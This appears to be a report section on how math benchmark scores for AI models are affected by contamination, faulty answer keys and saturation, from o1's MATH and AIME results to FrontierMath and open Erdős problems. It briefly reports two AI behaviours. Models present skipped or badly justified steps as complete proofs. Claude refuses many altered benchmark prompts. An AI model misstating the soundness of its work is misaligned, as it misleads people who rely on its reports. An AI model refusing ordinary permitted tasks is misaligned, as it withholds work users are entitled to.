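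Another reason not to treat every drop in score as a sign of a leak is that models can apparently struggle with a changed problem without having memorised the original. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, altered all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024, and all 18 models they tested did worse on the altered versions. Renaming variables lowered their scores only a little, while moving the same plan of proof to a new setting lowered them much more, even for the strongest models. Most of the older problems came from scanned books, and Hao and colleagues consider it unlikely that accurate digital copies were in ordinary web data.

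o1 had almost certainly seen some MATH problems in training, but memorised answers don't explain its score well. Training on close copies of the problems is a more serious possibility. The 94.8% is best understood as o1's accuracy on a familiar type of problem that it had probably practised a great deal. This judgement relies on results for o1-preview and o1-mini, because none of these studies reports one for the full o1.

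### AIME 2024 and o1's training dates

The case for a leak is weaker for AIME 2024, because the exam was new. OpenAI's developer documentation lists October 2023 as o1's knowledge cutoff, the date when its general training text ends. Students took the AIME a few months later, in early 2024.

The cutoff does not rule out a leak. After general training, OpenAI trained o1 further with what its system card calls "large-scale reinforcement learning" (OpenAI, 2024), and the company has not published the dates of the problems it used in that stage. Solutions appeared online in the roughly seven months between the exam and the announcement. Recent competition problems are an obvious source for this kind of training, so someone could have included the 2024 papers by accident. A cutoff also does not rule out training on older problems that resemble the new ones, or tuning.

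### Contests held after the model's release

A more direct check is to give the model an exam written after the model was released. *MathArena* describes a way to do this. When a contest publishes its problems, the team copies them into a standard format and checks them for errors. It runs each model with the settings its developer recommends and collects four answers to each problem. A program extracts and marks the final answers, a language model marks them separately, and a person reviews any disagreements. The score is the average over the four answers, with no majority voting.

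The team also used these results to estimate how inflated the scores on older exams were. It used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty, in case one year's papers were easier. For example, if students at a certain percentile got 8 of 15 questions right in 2025 and 7 in 2024, a model that scores 53% on the 2025 papers should score about 47% on the 2024 ones. If it scores 62% on the 2024 papers, its score is 15 points higher than expected. Repeating this for every percentile gives a line of expected scores.

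Most models scored 10 to 20 points above the line on AIME. QwQ-Preview-32B, another Alibaba model, beat its expected score by nearly 60%, which *MathArena* calls extreme contamination. The gaps were much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder and less widely known contest. This is consistent with training data containing AIME 2024 more often than HMMT 2024.

The method assumes that an exam that is easier for people is easier for models to the same degree. With only 30 problems a year, this could fail by chance, for instance if the 2024 exams had more of the algebra that models handle well. The models would then all score above the line, so their agreement is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for an outlier like QwQ.

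The most direct evidence about o1 comes from its scores on the 2025 contests. All scores below are single-sample accuracy in per cent. The AIME 2024 figures are from section one, and the other two columns are from *MathArena*.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.4 (September), 79.2 (December) | 81.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 11.7 | 5.8 |

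o1 did slightly better on the new papers than on the old ones, and its lead over GPT-4o was 70 points, compared with 65 in OpenAI's September figures. DeepSeek-R1, which had matched o1 on AIME 2024, fell almost 10 points and finished well behind it.

The comparison is not exact. Developers had access to the December version of o1 by the time of the 2025 contests, so 79.2% is probably the better baseline, which reduces the improvement to less than one problem. However, the 2025 test used o1's medium effort setting, while OpenAI had used the maximum for its September scores. The lower setting should have reduced o1's 2025 score.

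The team also searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly easier ones, already on sites such as Quora and Math Stack Exchange. This can't account for much of o1's score. Its average of 81.7% is 24.5 problems out of 30, so even if it got all eight right every time, it must have averaged 16.5 on the other 22, or 75%.

Sampling error is the larger limitation. *MathArena* gives a margin of 6.9 points for o1's 81.7%, but this treats repeated answers to the same question as answers to new questions. With only 30 questions, the margin could be as much as 14 points, and the margin on the difference between the two years could be about 20. The comparison could therefore miss a 10-point inflation of the 2024 score, but it would have clearly shown a leak large enough to lift a model from GPT-4o's level to o1's. Contamination probably added between zero and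 a few problems to o1's AIME score.

o1's 48.3% on HMMT might look like the true score of a model that had merely practised for the AIME. But every model in the comparison did worse on HMMT than on AIME, and so did the best students. The top 1% of contestants scored 66.8% on HMMT and 84.4% on AIME. The lower score is mainly a sign of harder problems, and only one of the 30 HMMT problems had a similar version online.

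By late 2026 the AIME 2025 papers have been public for well over a year, so they are no longer a clean test for new models either. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical changes to the text of the 2024 and 2025 problems. Most frontier models kept their accuracy, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Some open models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average.

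## The harder tests that replaced MATH and AIME

MATH became saturated in 2024 and AIME in 2025, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished between models. Researchers turned to newer contests, unpublished problems written by experts, full proofs graded by people, and research questions. By late 2026 the best models were near the maximum on most of these too, but they still failed on most open research problems.

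### Why the last few points are unreliable

OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, missing only 26 of the 500 problems. Sampling error alone could shift that count by about ten in either direction, and the testing method can have a larger effect. Vals AI drew its own 500 problems from MATH and lists o1 at 90.4%, or 48 missed. That 4.4-point difference is larger than the gap between first and eighteenth place in Vals AI's final ranking. OpenAI's o3 scored 94.6% in Vals AI's test, 98.1% in OpenAI's own, and 99.2% in Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*.

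Wrong answer keys also make top scores less reliable, because a model can lose points for correct answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen older tests by inspecting every question that at least one leading model had apparently got wrong. They reported that 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, were faulty, though their table lists 27 faulty questions out of 300, which is 9%. On most of the tests, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Stanford AI Lab found that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from bottom on GSM8K to second from top after the faulty questions were corrected.

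Vendrow and colleagues did not check MATH, and nobody appears to have measured its error rate. GPT-5 scored 99.4% in Artificial Analysis's test, so its answers differed from the answer key on only three problems. The key could contain many more errors only if GPT-5 had given the same wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised them, so the error rate is probably around 1% or less. That would explain only a few of o1's 26 misses, but it could explain all of GPT-5's.

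Some of the remaining errors are real mistakes. In a sample solution that Vals AI published, a model is asked to add 1/cos²10°, 1/sin²20° and 1/sin²40°. It correctly reduces the sum to 3 plus three squared cotangents and calculates them as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to 9, but the model writes 8 and answers 11 instead of 12.

OpenAI wrote in the o1 announcement that MATH and GSM8K no longer effectively distinguished recent frontier models, and it used AIME as its main mathematics test instead. By OpenAI's own figures, o1 still scored 34 points higher than GPT-4o on MATH, but o1's successors could gain at most another 5.2 points.

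### AIME and the newer contests

AIME remained a useful test for about a year longer than MATH. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME without tools, and that December it reported 100% for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI combined two existing difficulty ratings for competition problems into one scale and found that public models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5. GPT-5 solved more than 67% of problems rated 6 and 7, which are mostly olympiad problems.

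The simplest replacement is another contest of the same kind. A new exam's problems are less likely to have leaked, and a program can still mark the answers, but the protection against leaks lasts only while the exam is new, and there are usually few questions. o1 averaged 48.3% on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, so that contest left room to measure further improvement when AIME left little.

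Epoch AI also uses unofficial exams. Its *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* has 45 problems written by students in an olympiad training programme. Epoch AI considers them harder than the hardest MATH problems but easier than those in its own FrontierMath. Using 45 questions instead of 30 reduces the sampling error only slightly.

Comparisons between leading models now rarely include contests of this kind. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's new model in 2026, includes neither MATH nor AIME. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says a new test is increasingly unlikely to last more than a year.

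Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) traces the problem with classic reasoning benchmarks to three shared features: text-only questions, answers that are easy to mark, and tasks that experts can do within several hours but machines can't. It argues that a useful new test must drop at least one of these.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are much harder than those in MATH and AIME, but their answers are also easy to mark. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024, eight weeks after o1. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems and kept almost all of them private. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

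FrontierMath problems now come in four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. Each problem is worth one point, with no partial credit.

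When FrontierMath appeared, the leading models, including o1-preview, solved less than 2% of it. The following month OpenAI announced a much higher score for o3, though the size of the gain depends on the test conditions. According to a comment from Epoch AI under *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the announcement gave two scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, and Epoch AI did not know what produced the higher one. OpenAI had run the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI's results may have been higher because it used more computing, a better set-up around the model or a different selection of problems. The smaller o3-mini also had two very different scores, and Epoch AI measured it at 11%.

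#### Who had seen the problems

The o3 announcement also led to a dispute, because OpenAI had paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI's ownership and access. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open.

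OpenAI's access to the problems meant that outsiders could not rule out that it had trained o3 on them, though access alone does not prove that it did. The solutions withheld from OpenAI allow a partial check on later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had withheld solutions, so the check could easily miss a real ten-point advantage.

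A competitor's scores are better evidence of how well models can do without seeing the problems. OpenAI has exclusive access to FrontierMath problems, yet in OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0%. Models can evidently reach scores this high without that access, but this doesn't settle whether it helped o3.

#### Errors in the problems

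Secrecy also meant that few outsiders could check the problems for mistakes. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version released on 12 June, for which Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Even one of the public examples had been misstated, and several models had given the right answer to the question as written.

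In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 on one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts, with each doubling of attempts adding less. All models together had solved 57%. Epoch AI concluded that under 70% was within reach, but if about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors probably explain part of that limit.

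| Model | Tiers 1–3, old version (%) | Tier 4, old version (%) | Tier 4, corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 19 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50 | 38 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 87.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 97.6 |

The first three rows are Epoch AI's measurements, and the last three come from OpenAI's table. The corrections account for some of the jump between the two groups, so their Tier 4 scores are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%. FrontierMath began with scores below 2%, and less than two years later its hardest tier therefore has about as little room left for improvement as MATH had in 2025.

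### Proofs marked by people

All the tests so far check only the final answer, which a model can get right without a valid argument. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest possible value of x + y + z, where x, y and z are positive numbers whose product is 1. Setting all three equal to 1 gives the correct answer, 3, but a proof must show that no other choice gives less. Guessing that equal values are best doesn't always work. If x and y are at least 0 and add up to 2, the largest possible value of x² + y² is 4, but equal values give 2. Models can also guess the answer from a pattern in small cases, or make two mistakes that cancel out. Training that rewards only the final answer, as DeepSeek's did, rewards these solutions as much as sound ones.

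Correct answers are more likely to come with faulty reasoning as problems get harder. For *ProcessBench* (2024), experts looked for the first faulty step in solutions by open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. These models were weaker than o1, so o1's rate on MATH was probably lower.

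Stronger models still sometimes reach right answers by invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only by invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning led to 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers and 4 of GPT-5's 29. The questions were chosen because they had produced this error before, so the rates on ordinary problems should be much lower.

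The USA Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and markers grade the whole proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had people mark models' solutions to the 2025 problems. o1-pro, a version of o1 that used more computing per question, averaged 1.2 points out of 42. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 10.1.

Human contestants mostly fail because they find no solution, but the models almost always presented their work as a complete proof. They skipped steps or justified them badly, and o3-mini often called a crucial step "trivial". They also tended to repeat the same wrong approach on every attempt. Their algebra and arithmetic, the skills that matter most on AIME, were generally good.

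This weakness did not last long. In July 2025, unreleased systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. Official judges marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they applied to the students' work, as Epoch AI notes, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems.

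Human marking is slow and expensive, and an olympiad has only six problems a year. An olympiad also has the same ceiling problem as MATH, since a system can't score more than 42.

### Research mathematics

Research questions raise that ceiling. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had proved the answers but not published them, and they released the proofs encrypted, to be unlocked about a week later. OpenAI first thought that an internal model had probably solved six of the ten, then withdrew one. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted judged six of its system's proofs correct, though they disagreed about one of them. These results are less exact than an AIME score because there were only ten questions, the companies ran their own systems, and even specialists found it hard to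 agree on whether a proof was correct.

A test can also use problems that nobody has solved. This removes the risk that a model has seen the answer, but the result still needs checking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that were important, difficult and still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

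GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved two of the five every time and the other three only some of the time, so one attempt per problem understates what the model can do.

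The demand for a Lean proof also lowers the score. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model might find a correct argument and still run out of budget before finishing the Lean proof. Even so, the contrast with FrontierMath is large. Astra solved almost every Tier 4 problem, whose answers people already knew, but very few of the open problems.

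Outside such tests, companies choose which problems to work on and how much to spend, so their successes show what is possible but are little evidence of how often a model would succeed on a typical problem. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

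Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and released it on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Just over two years earlier, o1's score on school competition problems had counted as a measure of the frontier.
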